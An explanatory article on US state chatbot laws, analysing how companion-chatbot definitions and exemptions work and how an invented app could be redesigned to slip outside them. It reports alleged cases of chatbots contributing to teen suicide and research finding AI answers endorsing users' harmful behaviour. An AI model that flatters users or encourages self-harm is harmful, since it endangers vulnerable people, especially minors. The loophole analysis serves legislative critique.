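# Scope definitions in chatbot laws and how providers design around them

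## How a chatbot law decides whom it covers

Chatbot laws regulate companies whose software converses with people. In the United States, nearly all of them are state laws, and legislatures began passing them in large numbers only in 2025. A typical statute requires a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service, and keep sexual content and manipulative features away from minors. Many concern companion chatbots, which they define as systems able to simulate a social or emotional relationship. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers drove much of this legislation. In *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Tulfo and Liu (2026) describe one of the first such lawsuits, over a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after growing attached to a chatbot on Character.ai, and cite a survey in which 72% of teens had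 tried an AI companion.

Every chatbot law covers only some chatbots. A statute, and often each duty within it, applies only if certain facts hold about what the product does, who offers it, who is using it, and sometimes what the provider knows about that user. These facts are called coverage triggers. Many of them depend on product decisions, so a provider can sometimes escape a duty by changing the product while continuing the conduct that worried the legislature.

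### The chain of conditions

Colorado's HB 1263, for example, covers AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation and are offered to the public, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a law firm's summary of state statutes. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It excludes several kinds of product, including programs designed and marketed mainly for developers, for help with transactions, or for a business's internal work. The duties fall on the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available. Some duties protect every user, such as the notice that the service is AI, while others protect only minors, such as the ban on rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep a child chatting. To tell minors from adults, the operator must estimate users' ages by a commercially reasonable or generally accepted method.

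In general form, a duty binds a provider when all of these conditions hold:

1. The product fits the statute's definition of a chatbot or companion chatbot.
2. No exemption takes the product back out.
3. The provider is the operator.
4. The provider is above the size threshold, if the statute has one.
5. The user belongs to the class that the duty protects, usually minors.
6. The provider has the required state of knowledge about that user, if the duty depends on knowledge.

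Few statutes use all six. Size thresholds appear mostly in neighbouring laws. Orrick lists a California statute on customer service bots that applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and another, on political deepfakes, that applied only to platforms with at least a million California users before a federal court blocked it. Knowledge conditions are common. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a survey of the statutes, found that most of the companion laws impose their duties toward minors when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

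The operator condition is probably the hardest to avoid. In *Chatbot laws*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain that an organisation that offers a bot to the public is responsible for it, whichever company built the underlying model. A small app company that rents its model from a large laboratory cannot pass this duty on to the laboratory.

Because the conditions are joined by "and", an enforcer has to establish all of them, while a provider needs to defeat only one. A provider whose product falls outside the definition has no duties under the statute, but one that merely lacks the required knowledge of a user's age avoids only the duties toward minors. This is because the laws that Eichen and Leong reviewed impose a short set of duties toward everyone and a further set toward minors.

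Legislators have reasons for attaching so many conditions. Tulfo and Liu quote a trade group, the Chamber of Progress, which objected that one federal bill defined "AI chatbot" so broadly that it could cut young people off from AI tutors and language-learning bots. But wording that exempts a tutor may also exempt a companion app that presents itself as one. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write the rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. A company that wins an exemption while a bill is being drafted does not have to redesign its product later to fall outside the law.

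### The laws so far

Five states passed chatbot-specific statutes in 2025, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. The statutes have little in common. Maine's requires a clear notice where a reasonable consumer might mistake an AI chatbot for a person. New Hampshire's makes providers liable if their systems "knowingly" encourage a child toward harmful conduct, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). Utah's covers mental health chatbots. Only New York's and California's set rules for companion chatbots. New York's took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, on January 1, 2026.

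States then began passing laws faster. Washington and Oregon enacted companion laws in March 2026, and Idaho and Nebraska followed in April, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). By June, Eichen and Leong counted eleven states, and a bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature. By September 1, Tobey and colleagues counted twelve: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

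California and New York have since legislated again. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of California bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits from July 2027. SB 867 bans, until 2031, toys that contain a companion chatbot. On October 28 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second companion law, which bars twelve categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18. It also requires providers to check ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

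The count in early December 2026 therefore depends on what is counted. Twelve states have companion laws, the same number as in September, but they now have at least fourteen such statutes, or fifteen with the toy ban. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which also covers other kinds of chatbot, listed sixteen enacted laws in fifteen states in late August, and the three added in the autumn bring the total to at least nineteen. More may follow, as Michigan's SB 760 had passed one chamber and was still pending in mid-November.

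Most of these laws are not yet in effect. In September, the companion statutes were in force only in New York, California and Hawaii. The statutes in Colorado, Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, and those in Idaho and Nebraska on July 1 that year.

Congress has yet to enact a chatbot law. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which would ban relationship-simulating companions for minors. In June, the House passed a children's safety package with chatbot provisions by 267 to 117, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, which Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described as setting up a clash with the House. Democrats won both chambers in November, which upset Republican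 plans to override state AI laws, according to Rijo (2026) in *Democrats win Congress*. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress.

### Formal redesign, substantive redesign and concealment

Bramble is an invented companion app with 600,000 monthly users. Its users register accounts, and the app retains what they said in earlier sessions and sends them unprompted questions about how they feel. Its terms restrict the service to people aged 13 and over, but nobody checks users' ages.

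If a statute protects only account holders, meaning registered users, Bramble's operator could drop the registration screen and let people chat straight away. The duty would no longer apply, and a lonely 14-year-old would have the same conversations as before. This is a formal redesign, a product change that escapes a coverage trigger but leaves in place the conduct the law was aimed at. Removing the emotional check-ins and the affectionate persona, so that the app no longer simulated a relationship, would be a substantive redesign. The app would again fall outside a companion law, this time because the conduct had stopped. Legislators can count the second outcome as a success even though the provider ends up with no duties.

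Real changes can be harder to classify. Character.ai told Tulfo and Liu that in 2025 it removed open-ended chat for users under 18. That change is plainly substantive for users the company identifies as minors, but it changes nothing for a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult, so its effect depends on how well the company knows its users' ages. Other changes remove only part of a harm. Bramble might be less absorbing without its memory, but it would still send a check-in every evening.

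If Bramble's operator announced that the app no longer remembered anyone but secretly kept a profile of each user, the law would still cover the app and the operator would be violating it. Audits, whistleblowers and subpoenas can expose a concealed violation like this. They are of little use against a formal redesign, which a company can carry out openly and describe truthfully to any investigator. To address a formal redesign, a state has to reword the statute or rely on another law.

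### What the provider compares

A provider that looked only at money would comply, redesign its product or ignore the law, whichever cost least. Complying costs C. Redesigning costs R plus the lost revenue, L. Ignoring the law has an expected cost of p × F, where p is the probability of having to pay a penalty and F is its amount.

The yearly figures below are invented for Bramble. The $6 million penalty assumes that 6,000 users (1% of the total) each recover $1,000, the minimum California's companion law allows an injured person per violation.

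| Choice | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | age checks, filters, audit | $900,000 |
| Formal redesign | $150,000 + $250,000 lost revenue | $400,000 |
| Substantive redesign | $100,000 + $1,300,000 lost revenue | $1,400,000 |
| Ignore the law, 5% chance of paying | 0.05 × $6 million | $300,000 |
| Ignore the law, 10% chance of paying | 0.10 × $6 million | $600,000 |
| Ignore the law, 20% chance of paying | 0.20 × $6 million | $1,200,000 |

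At a 5% chance of paying the penalty, Bramble's cheapest option is to ignore the law. At 10%, its cheapest option is the formal redesign, and raising the penalty further doesn't change this, because the redesign costs $400,000, which is less than complying. Now suppose the legislature rewords the statute so that the formal redesign no longer works. At 10%, Bramble goes back to ignoring the law, since the expected penalty of $600,000 is less than the $900,000 cost of complying. It complies only at 20%. On these figures, the state needs both heavier enforcement and better wording to get Bramble to comply.

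Real penalties are hard to enter in such a table, mainly because they depend on how a court counts violations. New York's second law carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). If a court treated an unlawful feature as a single violation, Bramble could easily afford the maximum every year. If it counted each of 1,000 affected minors separately, the maximum would be $25 million. The law could also lead to an order to shut the chatbot down or destroy its data, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, Associated Press, 2026). A company with one product might fear such an order more than any fine.

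The table probably understates the cost of formal redesign a little. Definitions differ between states, so a change that takes Bramble outside one statute may leave it inside another. The operator would then have to design the app to fall outside each state's definition or run several versions of it. General consumer protection law also applies to products that no chatbot statute covers. Eight states relied on it when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. A provider that escapes a chatbot law therefore still faces some expected penalty, which the table omits.

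### Four questions about a coverage trigger

How easily a coverage trigger gives way depends on the answers to four questions:

- **Who controls the trigger fact?** Bramble's operator decides whether the app has accounts and whether it remembers people. It does not decide how old they are, but it does decide whether to ask.
- **What does changing it cost?** Removing a registration screen is cheap. Removing the check-ins could be expensive if they are what brings people back each day.
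- **Does the change remove the harm?** If it does, the redesign is substantive and the legislature has little to complain of.
- **Can an enforcer observe the fact?** An investigator can install Bramble and wait for a check-in to arrive. What its staff know about a given user's age is out of sight without internal documents or testimony.

An enforcer also needs a clear line to measure the fact against. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories in New York's second law are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Vague wording gives a provider room to argue that a feature falls outside the law, but it also makes a narrow formal redesign risky, because the provider cannot be sure a court will agree that the law doesn't cover the product.

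### An older law with the same structure

The companion statutes are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so the best evidence on how providers respond to coverage triggers comes from an older law. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to govern the collection of personal data from children under 13. It covers websites and online services directed to children, as judged by their content, marketing and audience. It covers other services only if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. Covered services must tell parents what they collect and obtain their verifiable consent first. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the act, and state attorneys general can also sue. Many general-audience services responded by setting a minimum age of 13 in their terms, which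 is the origin of rules like Bramble's. For more than 25 years, the Commission has dealt with companies that set such a limit but made little effort to find out whether users followed it.

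## Definitions based on memory, emotional behaviour and capability

Legislators who write chatbot laws have to decide which software counts as a companion, and they have done so in different ways. Some list behaviours, such as remembering the user. Others consider what the product could do for a lonely person or what its maker intended, and a few states cover almost anything that holds a conversation. Bramble, the invented companion app, remembers its users and sends them check-ins in the evening. Whether dropping one of those features would take it outside the law depends on which kind of definition applies.

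### New York's three behaviours

New York's 2025 law has the most specific test. Under the official text, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by:

1. retaining information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences, in order to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged;
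2. asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law joins the three behaviours with "and", so on an ordinary reading it covers only a product that does all of them. On that reading, Bramble's operator could take the product outside the law by removing any one of the three.

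| Version of Bramble | Remembers users | Asks unprompted emotional questions | Sustains personal dialogue | 2025 law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory off | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check-ins off | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both off | No | No | Yes | No |

The law covers only chatbots that show all three behaviours. If a chatbot lacks any one of them, its operator has none of the duties that Mitrani summarises in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*: telling users that they are talking to an AI, making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements, and referring the people who make them to a crisis service. With its check-ins off, Bramble could still hold long, affectionate conversations with a 14-year-old and remember them all, and this law would not require its operator to do anything if the teenager mentioned suicide.

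Switching off memory is less straightforward than it appears in the table. A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time a user writes, the app sends the model the conversation so far, and a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations. Bramble's operator could delete the notes but keep each user in one continuous thread, so that the model would still receive last week's messages with each new one. The definition refers to "prior interactions or user sessions", so a court might well treat the thread as retained information. To be safe, the operator would have to start every conversation without earlier messages or notes, a change users would notice.

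The check-ins raise a similar problem. A check-in sent at eight in the evening is plainly unprompted. But if a user mentions a fight at school and the bot replies "How did that make you feel?", that question may also go beyond a direct response. An operator that wanted certainty would have to suppress these follow-ups too, which would make the app noticeably colder. A smaller change would be to add a button labelled "Ask me about my day". A user who taps it has arguably prompted the question, and the conversation then goes on as before.

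Other legislatures have borrowed this pattern. In February, Gluck and Fryc (2026) found it in bills from Virginia, Tennessee, Washington, New Mexico and Michigan, as reported in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*. The Washington, New Mexico and Michigan bills required the unprompted questions to be about emotions. The Virginia and Tennessee bills did not, so they could also cover an app that asked each evening whether the user had finished an essay.

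### Capability, intent and simulated conversation

The definition of a companion chatbot in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) depends on what a product is able to do. A companion chatbot adapts its replies to the user, sounds human and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by exhibiting anthropomorphic (human-like) features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

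Stopping the check-ins would not take Bramble outside this definition, since an app that waits for the user to speak first can still meet a teenager's social needs. The effect of removing memory is less clear, because it depends on how "including by" is read. If the two items that follow are examples, Bramble remains a companion chatbot even if it forgets its users. If they are requirements, as the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* seems to assume, the operator could argue that an app that forgets everyone cannot sustain a relationship. The first reading looks better, since "including" usually introduces examples. Even on the second, a character with the same name and manner every evening might sustain a relationship without stored notes, because the user would remember earlier conversations.

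The capability test probably also covers products that are not sold as companions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of SB 1119, argues that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. SB 1119 reuses SB 243's definition, so the analysis is some evidence of how legislators understood the wording, though it does not bind a court. The Future of Privacy Forum, by contrast, expected providers of general-purpose tools to remain unsure whether the law covered them.

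Connecticut's definition resembles California's but leaves out social needs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and, in a separately numbered requirement, "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Without memory, Bramble would have a better argument in Connecticut than in California that it falls outside the definition.

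Tobey and colleagues place Connecticut in a broader group, with Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video. The enacted Connecticut wording does not fit that description, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also treats it as more targeted. In the other four states, neither memory nor emotional questions affect coverage. Bramble could avoid coverage there only through an exemption or by ceasing to hold conversations, although Colorado's law also requires that simulating conversation be the system's primary function.

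The federal GUARD Act takes a fourth approach, based on intent. As Gluck and Fryc describe the bill, it covers companions that their developers designed or marketed to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships. Because either design or marketing is enough, Bramble could not escape the bill by changing only its advertising. If it called itself a journaling assistant but kept the hidden instructions that tell the model to be affectionate, those instructions would be evidence of design, though an investigator would need internal documents to find them. A general assistant whose makers never intended companionship would fall outside the bill, however attached its users became. Public statements could undermine that defence. The California committee notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

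New York's 2025 definition also has an intent element, in the words "designed to simulate". The maker of a general assistant that did all three listed things could still argue that it had not designed the assistant to simulate a relationship.

The next table applies Bramble's possible changes to each definition and leaves exemptions aside.

| Law or bill | What brings a product in | Memory off | Check-ins off | Both off, sold as a general assistant |
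|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Three behaviours together | Out | Out | Out |
| California SB 243 | Capability to meet social needs | Probably in | In | Probably in |
| Connecticut | Human-like responses and a sustainable relationship | Arguable | In | Arguable |
| GUARD Act | Design or marketing as a relationship | In | In | Depends on evidence of design |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Simulated conversation | In | In | In |
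| Colorado | Mainly simulated conversation | In | In | Probably in |

So far these workarounds are hypothetical. Neither the legal commentary on the statutes nor the California committee's list of companies' safety changes describes a provider that altered memory or prompting to fall outside a definition. The only memory change on the list is OpenAI's option for parents to turn off memory and chat history on a teenager's account. The committee attributes all the listed changes to lawsuits and growing concern about harm to children.

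The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a company that redesigned its product for legal reasons would not need to announce it. But New York's 2025 law also gives providers little reason to redesign, since a notice and a crisis protocol probably cost less than losing a feature that brings people back every evening. The incentive to redesign grows as legislatures attach heavier duties to the same kind of definition.

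### New York's second law turns behaviours into restrictions

New York's 2026 law, S9051B, starts from a much wider definition. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". None of the changes in the table would take Bramble outside this definition. The law then bars operators from offering twelve listed unsafe features to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked.

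Several of the twelve restricted features are behaviours that helped to define a companion in 2025. The new law describes unprompted emotional questions in nearly the same words, but also restricts unprompted "content regarding the user's emotions", so a remark such as "You seemed sad yesterday" is covered even though it isn't a question. Where the earlier definition referred to memory, the new law limits the use of personal information. The bot also may not state or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. Other items cover claims to be human, flattery, sexual material and encouragement to self-harm or keep secrets.

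Bramble's operator therefore gains less from ending the check-ins under the 2026 law. That change released the operator from every duty under the 2025 law, but now it satisfies only one restriction and leaves eleven in force.

The attorney general can also add features by regulation if they simulate companionship. If Bramble replaced its check-ins with a counter showing how many days the user and the bot had been "friends", the state could restrict the counter without a new statute.

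Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Fox Rothschild pointed out that earlier companion laws rely largely on reasonable measures to reduce risk, while this one prohibits features outright. Under the earlier laws, an operator with a good filter could defend itself when a bad reply slipped through. The new law contains no explicit defence of this kind, but it restricts "design features" that generate the listed outputs, so an operator could argue that one stray compliment is an accident rather than a feature of the design.

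The two New York laws may leave a gap in crisis referrals for minors. The 2025 law, which S9051B leaves in force, requires operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. S9051B has no such requirement, though it restricts outputs that promote suicide or discourage a child from seeking help. If Bramble's operator gives minors a version without unprompted emotional questions, as S9051B requires, that version no longer meets all three parts of the 2025 law's definition of an AI companion. The operator could then argue that it has no duty to refer those minors. A court could avoid this result by treating Bramble as a single system, which still sends check-ins to adults. Applying the referral duty to every AI companion covered by S9051B would close the gap.

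### What the memory limit allows

The restriction on memory covers information about a user's mental or physical health or well-being, and "matters personal to the user". A chatbot may not use such information with a minor if the chatbot acquired it "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". It may therefore use this information only if it comes from the current session and is no more than twelve hours old.

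The law does not define "session". Suppose a 15-year-old tells Bramble at 4 p.m. that she has been skipping meals, closes the app and comes back at 9 p.m. If closing the app ends the session, Bramble may not use what she told it. If the operator treats a session as lasting until the user logs out, Bramble may bring it up, because the information is five hours old and from the same session. By 7 a.m. the next day, the information is fifteen hours old and Bramble may not use it under either definition.

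A provider can therefore gain at most twelve hours from the missing definition, which is still long enough for a conversation to last from the end of school to bedtime. A drafter could close the gap by defining a session as ending after, say, thirty minutes without a message.

The wording around the time limit leaves other loopholes. LaCasse quotes Governor Hochul's claim that chatbots may no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. But the memory limit restricts using the information during a conversation and does not itself require the operator to delete it. Bramble could store everything a child wrote and start using it again once she proved she had turned 18.

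The information must also be "acquired from the user". If the user repeats it, the operator acquires it again and the twelve hours restart. Bramble could put a button beside yesterday's conversation that pastes the old text into today's, then argue that the user had just supplied it. An operator might also argue that a note the model wrote for itself, such as "calms down when reassured", was inferred by the software and not acquired from the user. That argument seems weak when the inference rests entirely on what the user wrote, but the wording does not rule it out.

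The version of California's SB 1119 before the Assembly committee in July handled both points differently. It defined persistent memory as the use of "information or analysis from prior conversations", which plainly includes the model's own notes. It also required children's accounts to default to permanent deletion of conversations within 48 hours, unless a parent consented to longer memory. This rule concerned storage, whereas New York's concerns use and doesn't let parents relax it.

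### Foreseeable harm: AB 1064 and Connecticut

A legislature can also restrict a product based on the harm it might do rather than its features. California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

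A simple calculation supports Newsom's worry. Suppose 60,000 of Bramble's users are minors, each receives 20 replies a day, and one reply in a million encourages self-harm despite the operator's filters. Bramble then sends minors 1.2 million replies a day, about one of which encourages self-harm. An operator that has measured this rate can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Language models produce varied replies and users push them in unexpected directions, so no provider could honestly promise a rate of zero. Supporters could reply that a product that encourages a child to self-harm every day should not be offered to children. They would then be defending the bill as a ban, which is how Newsom said it would work.

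AB 1064 combined this severe rule with a narrow definition. Gluck and Fryc put that definition in the same behavioural group as the one in New York's 2025 law. If AB 1064 required all the listed behaviours, as New York's law does, a provider could have avoided the near-ban by switching off memory, and the severity of the rule would have made that redesign worthwhile.

Connecticut considered similar language before settling on milder wording. A Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026) describes a version of the bill that prohibited offering minors any companion "capable of" certain harmful acts. In May, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) quoted a version that applied if it was "reasonably foreseeable that" the companion "is capable of" those acts. The foreseeability condition would have excused operators for harms nobody could have expected, but families had by then sued over chatbots and self-harm,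 so a company would have struggled to claim that self-harm was unexpected.

The governor signed the final Act on May 27, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*, and its rule for minors requires precautions instead. An operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 must have measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed conduct. In September, Tobey and colleagues still described the foreseeability test as Connecticut's law, so companies that rely on such summaries may be preparing for a stricter rule than the one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

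Under the enacted rule, Bramble's one harmful reply a day would not by itself put the operator in breach. Compliance would depend on whether the operator's filters matched those of comparable companies. This test is far easier to satisfy, and it does not require a provider to withdraw a product because of rare failures. Its weakness is that the industry partly sets the standard, so a poor filter may be enough to comply if most companion apps use poor filters.

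Rules about harmful outputs have an advantage over definitions based on features. Once Connecticut's law covers the Bramble app, switching off its memory doesn't reduce the operator's duties on self-harm unless the change takes the app out of the law's definition altogether.

### The case against broad definitions

Broad definitions cover products that few legislators had in mind. Almost any modern chatbot gives the ongoing, adaptive responses described in S9051B. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation by the end of October on whether general-purpose assistants are included, though nothing in the wording suggests they are excluded. Some bills use even broader definitions, based on simulated conversation without any reference to AI. Gluck and Fryc note that these may include old customer service menus that follow a fixed script.

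Under the New York restrictions, a homework helper must not imply a "professional relationship" or an "authority figure role" with a minor, so a bot that introduces itself as the student's tutor risks breaking the rule. It must not offer "personal opinions", which might include saying that a second draft is better than the first. Flattery is also undefined, so praise such as "great question" could count. By contrast, the July version of California's SB 1119 defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences for the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Under that wording, the bot could probably encourage a nervous student but not tell her that nobody else understands her.

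Industry groups have objected to the bills' costs as well as their vagueness. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that called SB 1119 overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said it would hurt startups disproportionately. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that technology and business groups opposed New York's S9051B. The Assembly still passed it unanimously. Alex Bores, its Assembly sponsor, answered the opposition by citing Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death by suicide.

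That case is also the best argument for a broad definition. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several deaths and attacks that families, investigators or court filings have linked to it. These are mostly allegations, but they concern the kind of product that a narrow companion definition might miss. A law that covered only apps that ask unprompted emotional questions would leave a teenager unprotected if he opened a homework tool and started talking about himself.

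The same analysis cites research relevant to whether laws should regulate memory. Cheng and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. A single flattering exchange made people less willing to repair a conflict. This kind of harm can occur without memory, so a definition that requires memory would exclude some products that cause it. However, Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs over many exchanges, and that personalisation may make this worse. If both are right, switching off memory removes some of the harm but leaves much of it, so it is reasonable for a law to restrict memory but not to cover only chatbots that have it.

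New York's restriction still covers many harmless uses of memory. A recipe assistant could not use a nut allergy that a 15-year-old mentioned yesterday, because that is information about physical health. A homework helper would have to ask a student about her dyslexia again every day. Supporters reply that a child can repeat herself, and that a company can't build an intimate profile into the conversation if it has to forget. The inconvenience seems tolerable for essay help, but the rule could be dangerous for allergies because children forget to mention things.

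The limit does the most damage in suicide prevention. If a minor says on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday asks an ambiguous question about medicine, a careful system would need Monday's conversation to recognize the risk. S9051B has no exception for safety, so using that information would appear to be an unsafe feature. Connecticut's law, by contrast, requires a further referral, consistent with clinical best practices, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts again after an earlier referral. An operator can do this within one conversation under both laws, but if the second statement comes a day later, the operator's system needs to remember the first. New York could add a sentence to the statute permitting memory for crisis detection and still keep its restriction on intimacy.

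The breadth of a definition also matters more as the duties attached to it grow. SB 243 required little of the general assistants it may have covered: a notice where a person might be misled, a published crisis protocol with annual reports, a warning about suitability for minors and, for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual material. SB 1119 ties risk assessments and independent audits to the same phrase, "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A company that could once comply without settling whether its assistant was a companion now has a reason to dispute that label or look for an exemption. New York's exemptions for customer service and research tools don't cover an assistant that can also talk about other subjects.

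## Exemptions for customer service, embedded chatbots and small providers

Exemptions matter most when a law's definition is broad. Nebraska and Idaho both have broad definitions, so their exclusions settle most of the hard cases. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) has seven exclusions, and the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has nine. Bramble might fall outside both laws if it became a feature of a diary app.

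### What each exemption invites

Nebraska exempts a program, such as a shoe shop's returns bot, that a business uses "solely for customer service" or strictly to give information about its own products. Bramble would struggle to qualify because it has no other product to support. Productivity exemptions offer more room. Idaho exempts a chatbot used only for "productivity purposes", so Bramble could call itself a planner that helps students organise their day and then asks how it went. California's SB 243 has a similar list but uses the phrase "productivity and analysis related to source information", which suggests tools that work on documents. Idaho's wording separates productivity from source information, which makes the planner argument easier.

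Idaho also exempts a chatbot that is a feature of a video game, provided it discusses only the game and avoids mental health, self-harm and material harmful to minors. A shopkeeper character who talks about swords easily qualifies. But the game's designer decides what the game is about. If Bramble's operator built a simple game in which the player shares a cottage with an affectionate character, conversation about their friendship would arguably be related to the game. The operator would have to stop the character from discussing a player's depression, and would have no duty under this law to refer that player to a crisis service.

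Nebraska exempts voice assistants that serve "a consumer electronic device". A phone is such a device, so Bramble could add a wake word and present its voice mode as a phone assistant. According to Gluck and Fryc, bills modelled on California's law exclude only stand-alone voice assistants. That description fits a kitchen speaker better than a phone app.

Nebraska and Idaho exempt programs "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic", but neither state requires the program to stay on its topic. Bramble's operator could say that its topic is friendship, though a court would probably find friendship neither narrow nor discrete. A chatbot about a single pop singer has a better claim to the exemption. If it runs on a general language model, a 13-year-old fan can still spend most of a conversation talking about her parents' divorce.

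One Idaho exemption covers services open only to individuals who have "a commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with the operator. The legislature probably had business software in mind, but a monthly subscription is also a commercial agreement in the ordinary sense. Bramble could end its free version and claim the exemption for everyone who pays. A court might answer that the neighbouring phrases describe dealings between businesses. Even if the argument succeeded, Bramble would lose the users who won't pay.

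### "Used only for", "primary function" and "primarily"

The qualifier in an exemption, such as "only", determines how much else a bot can do and still be exempt. SB 243 exempts bots "used only for" the purposes it lists. Before Governor Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) warned that a bot used primarily for customer service might still be a companion chatbot if it could also meet a user's social needs. Its examples included shopping assistants that remember preferences, bank bots that help customers manage stress, and "study buddy" bots that encourage students.

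The phrase leaves open whose use counts. A bank may use its bot only for customer service while a lonely customer uses it for company. The exemption holds if only the bank's use counts, but if the customer's use counts, the bank can lose the exemption through conduct it never intended. Crowell & Moring suggested that companies either limit what their bots can do or document customer service as the bot's primary purpose. Limiting the bot is safer under this wording, because documenting a primary purpose does not show that the bot has no other use.

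"Primarily" refers to a proportion, which a provider can change without changing the conduct that worried the legislature. Suppose an average Bramble user spends 20 minutes a day in the app, 18 of them (90%) talking to the bot. If the operator adds a feed of short videos and the user spends another 22 minutes watching them, conversation falls to 18 minutes out of 42, or 43%, even though the user talks to the bot for as long as before. An enforcer could measure something else, such as what the company advertises or what its subscribers pay for, but the statutes do not specify which measure to use.

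The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, covers a website or app that provides a chatbot "as its primary function". A social network with a built-in companion would therefore fall outside the bill without needing an exemption. The bill also excludes chatbots whose outputs are limited to an educational product that primarily offers instruction for building "any knowledge, skill, or craft". Because conversation is a skill, Bramble's provider could seek this exclusion by describing it as conversation practice for shy teenagers.

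Nebraska and Idaho use "primarily" more strictly in their exemption for business tools. A tool must be "primarily designed and marketed" for commercial use, so a provider cannot qualify by changing only its advertising.

### What a chatbot is able to do

New York's 2026 law, like its 2025 law, exempts customer service, internal business use, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. But under the New York State Senate's text of S9051B, all of these exemptions except the one for internal business use apply only if the companion "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

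This makes relabelling much less useful. If Bramble is marketed as a planner, an investigator can open the app and write that she has no friends. If the bot responds with a sympathetic conversation, that is strong evidence that the exemption doesn't apply, whatever the marketing says, and she needs no internal documents to get it. To keep the exemption, the operator would have to substantively redesign the bot so that it doesn't hold such conversations.

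| Wording | Example | What an enforcer would look for | Bramble's easiest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Used only for" or "solely" | California, Idaho, Nebraska | Regular use for something else | Describe emotional chat as support |
| "Primarily designed and marketed" | Nebraska, Idaho | Design records and advertising | Change both, at least on paper |
| "Primary function" | CHATBOT Act | The main thing the service provides | Add other features |
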